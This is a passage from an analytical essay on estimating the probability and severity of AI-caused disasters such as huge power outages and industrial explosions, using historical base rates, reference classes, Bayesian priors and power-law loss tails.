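The quantity of explosives stored is a poor guide to the force of an explosion. *Explosion analysis from images* (2020) compares estimates of the Beirut explosion's yield, most of them between 0.3 and 1.1 kilotons. The Halifax explosion was about three to ten times as powerful, although the Mont-Blanc carried slightly less explosive material by weight than the Beirut warehouse held.

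A forecaster who studies only disasters cannot tell how dangerous these shared features are, because the same features may be just as common where nothing goes wrong. The other munitions ships that left New York in 1917 also carried concentrated hazards, and some presumably passed close to people who knew nothing about the cargo. To estimate the risk per voyage, a forecaster would need to know how many such voyages ended safely.

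Halifax had a milder accident in July 1945, when an ammunition barge blew up at the naval magazine on Bedford Basin and set off explosions for about a day. Safety rules had been relaxed then too. In the rush to disarm ships after the war, according to Legion Magazine, the navy let three vessels unload at once instead of one and piled munitions outside the storage buildings. But this time the authorities had contingency plans and evacuated much of the city's northern half. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Bedford Magazine Explosion* records only one death. The low toll can't be credited entirely to the evacuation, because none of the explosions came near the force of the one in 1917.

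### What an AI system would have to reach

An AI error can kill on this scale only if it affects something that can kill many people at once, such as a chemical plant or warehouse, a ship with dangerous cargo, a dam, an aircraft or a weapon. Software already influences many of these, and AI is starting to take over some of the work. In early 2022, for example, the engineering company Yokogawa let a learning algorithm control valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days.

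A bad command to a valve should not be enough to cause a disaster. Well-designed plants have relief valves that open when pressure gets too high and automatic shutdown systems that work independently of the main controls. Operators can also intervene, and limits on how much hazardous material a site may store reduce the harm if everything else fails. For an AI fault to kill hundreds of people, several of these protections would usually have to fail or already be out of order.

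Bhopal shows the danger of assuming that a plant's protections work. Managers had switched off the refrigeration, and the flare tower, which was meant to burn escaping gas, was out of service for repairs. An engineer who judged the plant from its design drawings would have greatly underestimated the danger. The risk from adding AI to such a plant depends heavily on maintenance decisions unrelated to AI.

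AI could also contribute to a disaster without controlling any machinery. In Beirut and Tianjin, much of the danger came from decisions about where to keep chemicals and from poor information about them. An AI system could repeat those mistakes by misreading a cargo declaration, approving an unsafe storage plan or leaving the contents of a warehouse out of a message to firefighters. People would often have days or years to notice a storage error, but they may notice and still do nothing, as happened in Beirut. The same technology could reduce the risk by matching a burning ship to its cargo list within seconds and warning everyone nearby.

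The risk of deliberate misuse is harder to judge from past accidents. An attacker can look for a poorly protected site and try to disable several safeguards at once, whereas an accidental fault has to coincide with other failures by chance to cause a disaster. But the attacker still needs access to the site or to dangerous materials, and AI advice alone provides neither.

Because of these barriers, the AI share of accidental disasters at sites like these, meaning the fraction in which AI would be a necessary cause, is probably still small. It could grow quickly if companies gave AI systems direct control of hazardous equipment and let the independent protections lapse to save money.

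### Why outages and explosions need separate estimates

The Halifax Explosion killed 1,782 people. Nova Scotia Archives' *'A Vision of Regeneration'* gives the metropolitan area's population as 65,000, which makes the death rate about 27,000 per million residents. That is more than 2,000 times the rate in New York City from the 2003 blackout, which was linked to about 11 deaths per million residents there.

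The Halifax Explosion caused smaller financial losses than the 2003 blackout. Property damage in Halifax came to $35 million in 1917, or up to about C$730 million in today's money, which is at most about C$410,000 per death. If the 2003 blackout killed between 160 and 560 people, the range estimated earlier for a blackout of that size, it cost the United States between $7 million and $63 million per death. The comparison is rough because the blackout figure is mostly lost income and the Halifax figure covers only property.

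Halifax also resumed its wartime work quickly, though the city took far longer to recover. Scanlon found that the navy had declared the shipping channel clear by six o'clock that evening and that a convoy of 34 ships left five days after the explosion. Most of the merchant fleet had been anchored in Bedford Basin, where it escaped damage. Beirut fared worse because its explosion wrecked Lebanon's main port during an economic crisis and did billions of dollars of damage. A disaster at a single site can therefore hurt a small economy badly.

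Averaging such different events gives misleading answers. Suppose nine outages each kill 100 people and cost $7 billion, and one explosion kills 1,800 and costs $0.5 billion. The average disaster then kills 270 people and costs about $6.4 billion, which describes none of the ten. Only the explosion, one disaster in ten, passes a threshold of either 200 or 1,000 deaths, but a forecaster using the average would count all ten disasters at the first threshold and none at the second.

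The two kinds of disaster also arise under different conditions. A wide outage can start with a fault in software that many organisations share, and releasing updates in stages makes such an outage less likely. Staged updates would not have helped Halifax, where distance and a timely warning mattered most. A forecaster should therefore estimate the rate and the AI share separately for each kind.

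The estimates still have to allow for outages that cause releases. In 2017, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut power to a chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, and stopped the refrigeration that kept its organic peroxides stable. The chemicals warmed and caught fire. The authorities had already evacuated everyone within a mile and a half, and nobody died.

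## From past disasters to a probability

To estimate how often outages or explosions happen, a forecaster first has to decide which past cases to count. The 2003 blackout was a cascading failure, an accident involving faulty software, a blackout in a rich country and one of the few blackouts to hit about 50 million people. Each description places it in a different reference class with its own base rate, and its facts don't determine which class to use.

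### The reference class problem

Hájek (2007) states in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event can be classified in several ways and that its probability can change with the classification. He argues that this problem affects every account of probability that offers real guidance about what to expect, although philosophers had usually treated it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency.

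Hájek's remedy is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of a huge outage given the record of rich countries can then differ from the chance given the record of all countries without contradiction. But a forecaster who needs one number to act on still has to choose between them, and he concedes that this part of the problem remains.

Choosing a reference class is easier for people who make many predictions. An insurer with a million policies can see which ways of grouping drivers lead to errors and adjust the groups. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem in such settings but cannot solve it for an individual case. Forecasting a major AI disaster in the next few years is close to an individual case, but a forecaster can still try several classes and see how far the estimates differ.

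### Catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt, a computer scientist who studies AI, estimated a base rate from the deadliest events on record. He wrote a script that combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, divided each death toll by the world population at the time, and kept the 85 events that had killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade. Eleven of those 17 have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year.

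Among events of that size, those ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common. This implies a 0.2% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

These figures depend on patchy records. Older catastrophes are probably missing, because the recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The Taiping Rebellion also appears twice in the data, as a war and as a famine. The choice of starting date affects the figures too, because the list has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second.

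No technological accident killed nearly as many people as the wars, famines and epidemics. Steinhardt therefore asked what the causes of past catastrophes had in common. Some were large from the start, like a drought. Others spread by copying themselves, as diseases do, or through coordinated groups of people, as in wars. AI can copy itself, and he thinks developers could probably train it to coordinate better than humans do. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance over 25 years, which more than triples the implied yearly rate, from 0.2% to 0.65%. The whole increase comes from his judgment about AI, because the historical count contains no AI catastrophes.

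A forecaster can't simply scale these rates down to a near-term AI disaster. One percent of humanity is now more than 80 million people. If the proportional rule still held at 100,000 deaths, the level in the AIRO example, the world would have about 16 such catastrophes every year. Steinhardt found that the rule fails just below 1%, where recorded events are rarer than it predicts.

### Dozens of classes for AI

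In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of reference classes instead of two. He used them to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, would cause human extinction. Extinction is a far larger event than a near-term AI disaster, but his work shows most clearly how much the choice of class can change a forecast.

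The classes cover new intelligent species, known threats to human survival, earlier inventions, defective products, and AI systems to date. For each one, he estimated how often something comparable to extinction happened over ten years, over fifty years and per event. He also used governments and corporations to estimate how much of the world's resources AGI might control. He then averaged the results, giving more weight to the classes he found more convincing and the most to intelligent species.

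His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Even the average depends on the method. Over fifty years, the ordinary weighted average was 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, was 0.03%. For example, if one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, the ordinary average is 5% and the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.1%. They differ because the class with the highest estimate dominates the ordinary average, while the geometric mean gives a tiny estimate as much influence as a large one.

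The species classes show the reference class problem most clearly, because the same extinctions give a different rate for each class. After humans spread around the world, 67% of the genera of very large animals died out, so the rate is 67% if humans are the reference class. But humans are one of four genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other three, so the rate per great ape genus is 17%. Across the 72 genera of primates, it is 0.9%.

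Earlier inventions raise a different difficulty, because none of them has caused human extinction and the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff dealt with this by choosing a prior, a starting belief about the rate before any cases are in. His choice, the Jeffreys prior, has the same effect as adding half a disaster and half a safe case to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is

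0.5 / (n + 1)

He did the calculation once for broad categories of threatening invention and once for individual inventions. The estimates for the first ten years were 4.5% for categories and 0.5% for individual inventions, which correspond to about 10 categories and 91 inventions. Both calculations used the same history, but grouping inventions into categories made the next one look about eight times as dangerous.

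Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from, but replies that some are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, only the fate of large animals after humans arrived supports an extinction risk well above 50%.

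### A single vivid comparison

Public warnings tend to rely on one memorable case. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), has warned that AI could have a Hindenburg moment. The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people and helping to end passenger airship travel. RNZ (2026) reports his view that intense commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster that derails the industry.

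The Hindenburg comparison may well be right about how the public might react to a disaster. It can't be used to estimate the probability of one, because it leaves out the airship flights that ended safely and the new technologies that never had such a disaster. The Hindenburg disaster killed fewer people than LEAP's threshold of 50, so an AI accident could destroy confidence in the industry without counting as a major disaster.

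Goedecke compares the waiting times before the first disasters in rail and passenger flight in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*. The first public passenger locomotive entered service in 1825, and the first rail disaster with mass casualties came 17 years later. The wait for passenger flight was 11 years. As an illustration, an average wait of 14 years implies a rate of 7% a year and a 19% chance over three years. But both technologies were chosen because they had disasters, which biases the rate upwards. Counting years instead of use biases it downwards, since far more people use AI today than rode trains in 1842.

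### If AI takes over existing causes

A better estimate for outages starts from a count of outages. Suppose that AI creates no new kind of failure but takes over work in control rooms and software companies, and makes some of the errors that people and older programs used to make. The total rate r stays the same, and the AI share is s. The chance of at least one AI-caused outage in t years is then

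P = 1 − exp(−srt)

From January 2000 to late 2026, at least 14 outages cut power to about 50 million people or more, if India's blackouts of 30 and 31 July 2012 count as one. That is about 0.5 a year, which implies 1.5 in three years on average. For illustration, if AI causes 2% of such outages, the chance that it causes at least one in three years is 3%. The chance is 14% if AI causes 10% of them, and 36% if it causes 30%.

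The count of 14 is debatable. It leaves out the collapse of Nigeria's national grid in September 2023, which affected a country of more than 200 million people, many of whom have no grid connection. Starting the count in 1965 would add only one case, in Brazil in 1999, and would cut the rate to 0.24 a year. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh account for half of the 14. North America and western Europe account for three, the North American and Italian blackouts of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025. If AI enters control rooms in those two regions first, the relevant rate might be 0.11 a year, and an AI share of 10% would give a 3% chance over three years instead of 14%.

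The AI share is harder to estimate. If we assume that AI was a necessary cause of none of the 14 outages, the Jeffreys prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions gives a share of 0.5/15, or 3%, and a three-year chance of 5%. But most of those outages happened when there was hardly any AI for a grid operator to use. Only two of them, in Pakistan in January 2023 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting only those two gives a share of 0.5/3, or 17%, and a three-year chance of 22%. Neither figure accounts for how quickly operators are adopting AI now, which probably matters more than anything in the record.

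The share of disasters caused by AI also overlaps with the shares caused by other factors. Historical catastrophes often needed several causes at once, such as a famine that left people too weak to survive an epidemic. The 2003 blackout needed both overgrown trees and a failed alarm program. If AI were a necessary cause of 30% of outages, neglected maintenance could still be a necessary cause of 80%. A forecaster who divides 100% among the possible causes and gives AI the remainder will set AI's share too low.

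AI can cause a larger share of outages without increasing the total number. Suppose AI prevents enough failures to cut the total rate from 0.5 to 0.3 outages a year, while the share caused by AI rises from 2% to 20%. The three-year chance of an AI-caused outage then rises from 3% to 16%, even though there are 40% fewer outages overall.

A forecaster can add the separate estimate for explosions and toxic releases before the last step of the calculation. For example, if single-site disasters above the threshold also happened 0.5 times a year and the AI share were 1%, including them would raise the combined three-year chance from 14% to 15%.

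### If AI adds new disasters

AI could also cause disasters that would have had no equivalent without it, such as a common-mode failure in an AI model that many companies' products share. These disasters add to the old ones, so if they occur at rate q, the total rate is r + q, and the chance of at least one of these new disasters in t years is 1 − exp(−qt). Steinhardt's forecast has this form because he adds a risk from AI to a historical rate that includes no AI-caused disasters.

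Suppose again that existing causes produce 0.5 huge outages a year, and that AI adds another 0.05. The three-year chance of an AI-caused outage is 14%, the same as in the previous calculation, where AI caused 10% of the existing outages. But because AI now makes outages more frequent instead of replacing other causes, the chance of at least one huge outage from any cause rises from 78% to 81%. If AI both causes 10% of the existing outages and adds 0.05 new ones a year, the chance that it causes at least one over the three years is 26%.

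An increase that small would be almost impossible to see in the totals. At 0.05 a year, the extra outages would take about 800 years to exceed twice the normal random variation in the count. To detect AI's contribution, researchers would have to investigate individual outages, as the task force did in 2003.

History gives no value for q because these disasters, by definition, haven't happened before. An assumed rate of 1% a year gives a three-year chance of 3%, and a rate of 20% a year gives 45%. Two ways to narrow the range are to model how such a disaster would happen and to infer what we can about q from the absence of disasters so far.

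### Learning from quiet years

Suppose that no AI-caused event passed the chosen threshold in the first four years of wide use, from late 2022 to late 2026. That would be only weak evidence of a low rate, because four years is a short time. Even if such disasters happened once every four years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that period.

The traditional tool for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in N trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2). *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule breaks down when the data cover a period of time, because the answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides that period. Treating the four quiet years as four trials gives a 37.5% chance of a disaster in the next three years, while treating them as 48 monthly trials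 gives 42.4% from the same evidence.

The solution is to work with continuous time. Call the unknown yearly rate λ. Before looking at the data, the forecaster gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(a − 1), where a expresses the prior. A smaller a puts relatively more weight on low rates. If the true rate is λ, the chance of T quiet years is exp(−λT), so the forecaster multiplies each weight by that amount, which makes high rates less believable. The chance that the next t years are also quiet is exp(−λt) for each rate. Averaging over all the rates with the new weights gives (T/(T + t))^a, so the chance of at least one disaster is

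P = 1 − (T/(T + t))^a

After four years without a disaster, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − (4/7)^a. Setting a = 1 treats all disaster rates as equally likely at the start and gives 43%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend this value when no events have occurred yet, and it is equivalent to adding one imaginary disaster to the record. Setting a = 0.5, the Jeffreys prior for a rate, adds half a disaster and gives 24%. Setting a = 0.1 gives 5%, and the chance approaches zero as a does.

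Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does poorly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. AI disasters fit that description, at least for the higher thresholds. If AI has not yet killed 50 people in a single event, the rule with a = 1 gives a 43% chance that it will within three years. Because the formula doesn't include the death threshold, it gives the same 43% chance for an event that kills a million people, which is absurdly high.

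A forecaster can correct this by starting with evidence from outside AI. For illustration, suppose that other technologies suggest a rate of around 2% a year, and that the forecaster gives this evidence the same weight as observing one disaster in 50 years. The four quiet years then lengthen the record from 50 to 54 years, and the chance of a disaster in the next three years is 1 − 54/57, or 5.3%. Without the quiet years it would have been 5.7%. Four years without a disaster therefore have little effect on a forecast that starts with a reasonable amount of evidence, although they would dominate one that starts with none.

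Time may also be the wrong measure of exposure. Steinhardt raises the same question about the catastrophes he studied, because the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. Suppose the use of AI doubles every year and each unit of use carries the same risk. If the first year had one unit, the four quiet years had 15, and the next three will have 112. The chance of a disaster in those three years becomes 1 − (15/127)^a, which is 66% for a = 0.5 and 88% for a = 1. These figures are too high to take literally, because safeguards may improve and the priors remain crude. But if use were growing that fast, the quiet years would be much weaker evidence of safety.

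The table compares how much the answer changes with the assumptions and with the historical record. All the values are illustrative. The range of outage rates is the 95% confidence interval for 14 outages in 27 years.

| What changes | Values | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI share, with 0.5 outages a year | 2%, 10%, 30% | 3%, 14%, 36% |
| Outages a year, with an AI share of 10% | 0.28, 0.5, 0.87 | 8%, 14%, 23% |
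| Prior (a), after four quiet years | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 5%, 24%, 43% |
| Quiet years, with a = 0.5 | 5, 4, 3 | 21%, 24%, 29% |

The estimate is about three times as high with the highest plausible outage rate as with the lowest, while varying the AI share changes it by a factor of twelve. Moving the start of wide AI use a year earlier or later matters far less than the prior. More research into old blackouts would therefore improve the forecast only a little. It would help more to find out where grid operators and chemical plants already rely on AI and what happens when it fails.

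### Should such numbers guide policy?

Governments might do better to ignore the result if it depends mostly on assumptions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about forecasts of human extinction. They say that a state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a probability without a justification doesn't provide one. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject all three for extinction.

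Past cases can't supply a probability for losing control of a superintelligent machine, because nothing in history resembles it. Every reference class is imperfect, though, so this problem differs from other forecasting problems only in degree. Theory can sometimes replace experience. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk from huge asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it. Forecasts therefore rest on personal judgment, and they differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

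A good record on other questions doesn't settle which forecasters to trust, because exaggerating very small risks barely affects it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

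These objections are weaker for a disaster that kills hundreds of people. Outages, explosions and software failures have real reference classes, and engineers understand much of how they happen. The forecasts can also be checked within a few years. Overestimates are easier to detect because the probabilities are larger, but by the scaling rule in the essay, detecting the overestimates of a forecaster who never goes below 10% would still take on the order of 10,000 forecasts under the logarithmic score. No one will make that many forecasts about AI disasters, although forecasts on other subjects could help.

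The objection still mostly applies to the AI share. No class of past cases determines it, no theory predicts it, and informed people could defend anything from 2% to 30%. A forecast of 14% is therefore part measurement and part guess. Publishing the two parts separately would partly meet the demand for an explanation, since a reader who rejects the guess can substitute another and recalculate the forecast.

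Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or become forecasters. They leave out possible reasons the forecasts could be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. One reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sound policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

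The reader is right about the probability. Someone who considers AI shares of 2%, 10% and 30% equally likely should average the three resulting probabilities of a disaster, which gives about 18%, higher than the 14% from the 10% share alone. Uncertainty about the share doesn't justify picking the lowest figure. The burden of proof concerns who should have to justify a law and doesn't affect how likely a disaster is.

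Another reader pointed out that forecasters can't assume people will do nothing about AI risks, as they can with an asteroid, because companies work on reliability as part of making a product that sells. This applies to small disasters as much as large ones, so anyone forecasting AI-caused outages has to specify which precautions they assume. For example, if a utility reads that the risk is 36% and keeps AI away from its alarms, three years without such an outage won't prove the forecast wrong.

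Governments can sometimes act without settling on a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across the range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Suppose that a rule requiring companies to release AI updates in stages would cut the chance of an AI-caused outage by a tenth, and that such an outage costs $7 billion. Leaving deaths aside, the rule would be worth $21 million over three years if the chance is 3%, $98 million if it is 14% and about $250 million if it is 36%. It would be worthwhile at all three estimates if it cost $10 million and at none of them if it cost $500 million. If it cost $100 million, the decision would depend on the AI share.

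## Estimating how severe a disaster would be

Suppose there is a 14% chance that AI causes a huge outage within three years. The calculation behind that figure counts every outage above one fixed size the same way, whether it costs $5 billion or $500 billion. Some forecasts use thresholds far above any outage on record, and these also require a model of severity, which estimates how likely each size of loss is once a disaster happens.

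### Heavy tails

Some quantities stay fairly close to their average. No adult is ten times as tall as another. Disaster losses often have a heavy tail instead, which means that the few largest events make up much of the total. The usual model is a power law. Given a loss above m, the chance that it exceeds a larger amount x is

P = (x/m)^(−k)

The exponent k determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a smaller k means a heavier tail. Only the ratio of x to m matters, so going from $1 billion to $10 billion cuts the chance by the same factor as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. The table applies the formula to losses that have already passed $1 billion.

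| Exponent k | Above $10 billion | Above $100 billion | Above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.013% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

Lowering k from 1.3 to 0.7 makes a $100 billion loss 16 times as likely. Even k = 1.3 gives a heavy tail. If the probability of larger losses fell exponentially instead, and 5% of billion-dollar losses still passed $10 billion, only about one in 200 trillion would pass $100 billion.

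### How heavy is the tail for blackouts?

The standard way to estimate k is to take the natural logarithm of x/m for every past loss x above m, average the results and divide 1 by that average. For example, losses of $2 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion with m at $1 billion give k = 0.57. Without the largest loss, k would be 0.87. Estimates from short records therefore depend heavily on whether those records include a very large event.

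Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, used this approach on 24 datasets, including one of 211 US blackouts measured by the number of customers who lost power. The best fit covered the 59 blackouts that affected at least 230,000 customers and gave k = 1.3 ± 0.3. They then generated artificial datasets from a true power law and fitted a curve to each. In 62% of these datasets, the fit was worse than it was for the real blackouts, so a power law is plausible.

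A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, is also plausible. It looks nearly identical to a power law over the range of recorded blackouts, but its tail eventually falls faster, so it makes a disaster far beyond the record less likely. Because so few large blackouts have been recorded, Clauset and colleagues could not confidently rule out even an exponential tail.

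In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed 22 years of records, after correcting the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. For customers affected, they found k = 0.82 across North America, well below 1.3. The minimum blackout size used in the fit may explain much of the gap. Their best fit began at 90,000 customers, while another team they cite began at 291,000 and found k = 1.14. If the tail steepens as blackouts get larger, as a log-normal tail does, a higher minimum will tend to produce a higher k.

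These exponents are for customers, but forecasting financial losses requires one for dollars. Carreras and colleagues measured blackouts by megawatts of power lost and found k between 0.82 and 1.16, depending on the grid, though the lowest value came from a poor fit. Because larger blackouts last longer, they roughly assumed that cost grows as megawatts raised to the power 1.5, so a blackout ten times as large would cost about 32 times as much. Dividing the exponents by 1.5 converts them to dollars and gives k between 0.55 and 0.77. On this assumption, the bottom row of the table is a better guide to the cost of blackouts than the top row.

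Researchers also disagree about what produces the tail, which affects how far forecasters should extrapolate it. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) compared 427 blackouts with avalanches in a simulated sandpile and found a close match. The paper's explanation is that growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits and each big blackout prompts upgrades that pull it back, so the grid stays near the point where a small fault can grow to almost any size.

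*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead traces the tail of blackout sizes to the sizes of cities. When a grid breaks into islands and one fails, the number of people who lose power depends mostly on the size of that island's largest city. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, US city populations and blackouts have nearly the same exponent (1.37 and 1.3). If this explanation is right, blackouts should not get much larger than the biggest urban areas can produce.

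In some simulations, a blackout either stays very small or takes down a large fraction of the grid, so the distribution of blackout sizes has no smooth tail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) describes such models and examines how the pattern changes with the overload that lines can tolerate and the order in which they fail. If a real grid behaved like this, a curve fitted to its medium-sized blackouts could badly understate the chance of the largest.

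### Cyber losses

Past cyber losses are a closer match for an AI-caused software failure, and their tails look at least as heavy. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites estimates of k between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses, the same range as for nuclear accidents.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) uses a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020. Only 3,792 had both a known loss and enough information about the company. The average malicious data breach cost $25 million, but the median was $0.5 million, because a few huge losses raised the average. Estimates of k were mostly below 1 across industries and kinds of incident. The true tail may be somewhat lighter, because large losses are probably more likely to become public.

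The power law is in dispute here too. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites one finding that the number of identities lost in a breach follows a power law with k = 0.7 and another that log-normal distributions fit breach sizes, but neither finding is about losses in dollars.

Most of this evidence concerns losses at one organisation, whereas the CrowdStrike outage hit thousands at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study losses from events that hit multiple organisations. Only four cyber catastrophes in that period cost $1 billion or more, too few to fit a curve, so they added "cyber kittens", smaller events that also hit more than one organisation.

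An AI model grouped the claims by event and found more than 150 kittens. The team checked 600 claims by hand and found four mistakes. Because insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, the team ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims it had from each year. All four catastrophes, including CrowdStrike, ranked in the top ten.

Henderson and colleagues found a power law plausible, with events becoming five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size (an exponent k between 0.70 and 0.85). Extrapolating, they expect an event a hundred times as large as the biggest in their data about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. The loss estimate is less certain than the exponent because it depends on converting numbers of victims into dollar losses. For comparison, a hundred times Parametrix's estimate of the CrowdStrike losses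 would be $540 billion.

### Why the average can be infinite

Many of these estimates of k are below 1, and in that range the average loss isn't a useful number. If losses are divided into bands of $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on, each band has 10^(−k) times as many events as the one below it, but each event costs ten times as much on average. Each band therefore contributes 10^(1−k) times as much to the average loss as the one below it, which is an increase whenever k is below 1.

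At k = 1.3, each band adds half as much to the average as the one below it, and the average is $4.3 billion. At k = 1, every band adds the same amount, and at k = 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below it. The average is infinite whenever k is 1 or less, because the total grows without limit as bands are added.

Losses have an upper limit because both the money and the grid are finite. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the largest possible blackout in the western North American grid is about 150,000 megawatts, five times the largest on record. By their rule for costs, it would cost about 11 times as much. A forecaster who extends the curve to a loss a hundred times the record is therefore assuming that the outage lasts much longer or spreads beyond that grid.

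A limit makes the average finite, but when k is below 1, its size depends on where the limit is. For example, if any loss above $1 trillion counts as $1 trillion, the average is $24 billion at k = 0.7. Raising the limit to $10 trillion roughly doubles the average to about $50 billion. At k = 1.3, the same change raises the average only from $3.9 billion to $4.1 billion.

Chen and Wang accept that financial losses are finite but still defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the data better. They warn that adding a limit can produce varying or even misleading results. Averages of past losses can also mislead. Carreras and colleagues estimated from the western records that blackouts above 100 megawatts average about 1,500 megawatts. The average for a single year would come within 500 megawatts of that figure only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only about half the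 time. They advise against using averages for blackouts at all.

### Combining frequency and severity

An exceedance curve is a better summary. For each amount of loss, it plots the exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a given period will be greater than that amount. Carreras and colleagues express the curve for the western grid as counts. Over 200 years, they expect 243 blackouts above 1,000 megawatts, 45 above 5,000 and 18 above 10,000, or about one above 10,000 every 11 years.

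To build such a curve for AI-caused events, multiply the yearly rate r of losses above m by the AI share s and by the fraction of those losses that exceed x. The chance of at least one in t years is then

P = 1 − exp(−srt(x/m)^(−k))

Henderson and colleagues started from a list of 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, with a threshold of $800 million, which gives r = 0.8 per year. The table uses that rate with illustrative assumptions for the AI share (10%) and the exponent k (two values).

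| Single loss above | Any cause, k = 0.7 | Any cause, k = 1.3 | AI-caused, k = 0.7 | AI-caused, k = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 87% | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| $10 billion | 34% | 9% | 4% | 0.9% |
| $100 billion | 8% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| $220 billion | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

*Chance within three years*

The choice of exponent hardly matters at $1 billion, where there are enough events to count. At $100 billion, it changes the estimate by a factor of about 18, slightly more than the factor of 15 from raising the AI share from 2% to 30%. Forecasts of losses just above $1 billion therefore depend mainly on the AI share, but the exponent matters as well at $100 billion.

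As with the AI share, a forecaster who is unsure of k should average the probabilities given by its possible values. If k is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3, the three-year chance of a $100 billion loss from any cause is about 4%, compared with 1.9% for the middle value, k = 1. Nearly all of the 4% comes from the heavier tail, so a forecaster shouldn't ignore that tail without a good reason to think it very unlikely.

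The table also assumes that AI's share is the same at every loss size. It might be higher for the biggest losses if many of them were common-mode failures of a shared model. With an AI share of 30% at $100 billion and k = 0.7, the three-year chance of an AI-caused loss of that size would be 2.4% instead of 0.8%.

Deaths need a separate curve, because the costliest events are often not the deadliest. Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to deaths from terrorism between 1968 and 2006 and found k = 1.4. If AI-assisted attacks followed the same pattern, 1.5% of those that killed more than 50 people would kill more than 1,000, and about one in 42,000 would kill more than 100,000. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, in which the deadliest attack killed 2,749 people. An attacker would probably need a different kind of weapon to kill 100,000, and if AI made such weapons easier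 to obtain, the curve fitted to past attacks would no longer apply.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers have to hold enough money to cover disasters with no precedent. They can estimate the loss by describing a single disaster in detail and working through its consequences. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report that the insurance market Lloyd's of London produced with the University of Cambridge, does this for a cyberattack on the US power grid.

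In the scenario, hired hackers spend months planting malicious software in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. A few companies notice unusual traffic and clean their machines, but they don't tell one another. The hackers get into more than 100 sites, though protective relays prevent the attack from working at 57% of the control rooms. One day in July, the software burns out 50 generators, and operators shut down undamaged ones until they find the cause.

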